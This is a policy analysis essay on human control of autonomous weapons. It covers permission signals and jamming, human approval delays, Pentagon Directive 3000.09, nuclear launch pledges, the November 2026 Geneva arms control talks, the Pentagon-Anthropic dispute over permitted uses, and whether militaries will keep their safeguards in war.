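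Stop commands shorten the correction delay, but an enemy may jam them. Engineers can address this by designing weapons to attack only while they have a recent permission signal. Suppose each permission lasts ten minutes and staff need four minutes to notice that their drones are attacking the wrong targets. If they then stop renewing the permission, the attacks will end within 14 minutes of the first mistake, even if the enemy jams every signal. A drone that stops only when ordered to could keep attacking for the rest of its mission if the order is jammed.

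With this design, an enemy who jams the signal for ten minutes disarms every drone in range. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) considers jamming the strongest military argument for autonomy, because a weapon that depends on a link becomes useless without it. Longer permissions would reduce this problem but give a faulty drone more time to do harm. A short coded signal gets through jamming more easily than live video, so an army may be able to stop drones it can no longer steer. But an enemy who learned to forge the signals could ground the fleet or keep faulty drones attacking.

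### Slower updates and time to decide

Staged releases and mixed software are meant to prevent a whole fleet from failing together, though trials can miss rare triggers and separate programs share some mistakes. They also take time and money. If an army tests an update on 50 of its 1,000 drones for a month, the other 950 keep running software that the enemy may already know how to deceive. Maintaining four designs costs more because each needs its own spare parts, tests and training courses. An army would probably exempt urgent updates from the trial period, and in wartime it could classify most updates as urgent.

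Human approval is meant to catch individual errors, but it fails when people approve whatever the machine proposes. In April 2026, ARI proposed a five-second minimum for approvals, which would give people a little time to think. Urgent defence would be exempt. Commanders could also waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress.

Five seconds would still allow one operator to approve 12 targets a minute. Nor would five seconds have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had about a minute but lacked the information to see that the computer was wrong. ARI accepts that time alone is not enough and says operators also need training and displays that show the basis for the machine's recommendation. The proposal would have a larger effect by making human approval the norm and requiring commanders to justify exceptions. For that to work, the law would have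 to require a weapon to hold fire if nobody answers within five seconds, because a weapon that fires without an answer is a supervised autonomous weapon with a short delay.

The waiver is the weakest part of the plan. Commanders would have most reason to use it when jamming cut their links, which is also when nobody could correct a mistake.

ARI also wants Congress to make suppliers document each system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before they win a contract. Its example is Maven, which was trained on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Maven was little use for monitoring refugee movements, and its developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine. A document listing the places covered by the training data would have warned users of this limitation, but it would not reveal faults that the supplier had not found.

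### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, makes several of these safeguards policy. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

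The directive sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient confidence". It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum standards of risk and reliability. Testers can measure how often a weapon makes ordinary errors much more easily than how often a whole fleet will fail together. Measuring the rate of fleet-wide failure could take tens of thousands of missions.

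Many autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve each weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. A later version needs a new review if it has substantially different algorithms, targets or surroundings. Converting a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one also requires a review, even if the software change is small.

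| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous drone that searches for tanks | Required |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that attacks people | Required |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | Not required |
| Semi-autonomous drone with no autonomous mode | Not required |
| Mine, or software that attacks computer networks | Outside the directive |

Defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review, though they still have to pass the ordinary tests. The exemption is understandable, since armed forces have used these weapons for decades and need them urgently. But it would cover the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly jets in 2003.

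The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A recent defence law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about every waiver, but this notice does not itself stop the weapon. Earlier laws require the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report each year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

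The directive does not require a human to be able to stop every weapon. As Work explains, it leaves the form of control open and gives senior officials a process for approving or rejecting new uses of autonomy, including full autonomy. The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision could be read both as adding requirements and as giving developers a clearer path to approval.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had changed the directive itself that year. In March the Congressional Research Service still gave January 2023 as the latest revision, and in July Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for an update to the directive's definitions. The Pentagon is trying to speed up approvals in related areas, however. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone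 guidance*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance in November meant to shorten the process for buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones.

### Promises about nuclear launch

No treaty requires a human to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but several governments have promised that humans will. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of the steps that inform and carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision itself. Russia had made no equivalent public promise by then. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders, but by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to take the final step.

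These promises address the last step from a weapons accident to a global catastrophe. Countries give up little military advantage by making them, because a country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate after its leaders have taken time to think. But outsiders cannot check whether a government is keeping them. A human can also decide to use nuclear weapons because of a false warning from a machine, which the agreement between Biden and Xi does not cover. And none of the promises covers attacks on nuclear forces by swarms armed with ordinary explosives.

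### The Geneva conference of November 2026

A government planning a massacre could remove every technical safeguard from its own weapons. Only outside pressure could restrain it, and many states want that pressure to include a treaty. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating one. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

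Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. According to the legal news site Jurist, most participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary standards to immediate prohibitions. Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

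*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the conference's draft text grew weaker during the week. Early on, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

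The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Their expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028. The states gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty and will decide later whether the instrument should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The Swiss have a point, because the group must now produce a text by a set date. But Russia or the United States can still prevent that text from becoming binding.

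Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need American or Russian consent, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those earlier treaties, so the states most able to build huge fleets of autonomous weapons might stay out of this one too.

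Even a treaty that every state joined would be hard to enforce. An inspector can count drones but cannot tell from the outside whether they need human approval to attack, and a government could change the software after the inspector left. Limits on physical features, such as range or the amount of explosive, would be easier to check, but armed forces would find them harder to accept because they would also restrict remotely piloted drones.

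### Whether armed forces will keep the limits

Altmann and Sauer predict that competition will push armed forces towards full autonomy. The opposing prediction is that commanders will keep their safeguards because unreliable weapons lose battles and kill the troops who use them.

American policy in 2026 gives some support to the first prediction. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The officials in charge wrote that if Congress didn't pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary". The published deadlines don't loosen any rule on testing or human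 approval, and many of the drones will probably still have pilots, but a one-year deadline leaves less time to find faults.

A supplier can also set limits, as the AI company Anthropic tried to do. The Pentagon asked AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes" for their models (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei, its chief executive, said such weapons might prove critical for national defence but that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough to power them. Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain, arguing that an overly restricted model could shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism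 and had no basis for believing it would sabotage its model (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under another law, finding Hegseth's decision reasonable (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, which Morse thinks the full court will probably grant (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Its competitor OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first measures against Anthropic, so the Pentagon can still find a supplier when a single company refuses.

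Some past limits on weapons have lasted and others have not. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before bringing its crew to safety. Obeying this rule exposed the submarine to attack, and the United States abandoned it within hours of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Germany and Britain both held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but neither used it on the battlefield, even when Germany was losing. Each feared that the other would retaliate with gas, which would also have hampered the troops of the side using it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which were not at war but feared Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

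These cases suggest that armed forces keep a limit when breaking it would gain them little or bring retaliation. A rule requiring human approval for attacks looks more like the submarine rule than the ban on gas. It hampers an army most when the enemy is jamming its drones, and a rival will find it hard to threaten retaliation for breaking the rule if it cannot tell whether a human approved an attack.

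The war in Ukraine is the best current evidence for the more hopeful prediction. In October 2026, more than four and a half years after the full-scale invasion, Ukrainian soldiers still said that people decided whether to attack. They may be keeping this limit partly because software cannot reliably tell Ukrainian vehicles from Russian ones. If so, the limit may disappear once software can tell them apart, even if the software is no better at recognising civilians.

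Commanders' concern for their own troops may not protect civilians. Suppose that under heavy jamming, 100 drones that need human approval to strike destroy 20 enemy vehicles, one friendly vehicle and one civilian car. Without needing approval, they destroy 60 enemy vehicles, three friendly ones and 12 civilian cars. A commander who counts only military gains and losses would drop the approval requirement, because destroying 40 more enemy vehicles is worth losing two more friendly ones.

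The two predictions can both be right about different safeguards. Armies will probably keep testing whether their weapons attack friendly troops, and cheap drones will carry a single warhead whatever the rules are. In a desperate war, armies are more likely to give up slow software releases, small search areas that protect enemy civilians, and human approval when communications are jammed.

The claim that unreliable weapons lose battles also depends on commanders being able to tell which weapons are unreliable. They will soon notice a drone that often misses, but a rare fault shared by many weapons may stay hidden through years of victories.
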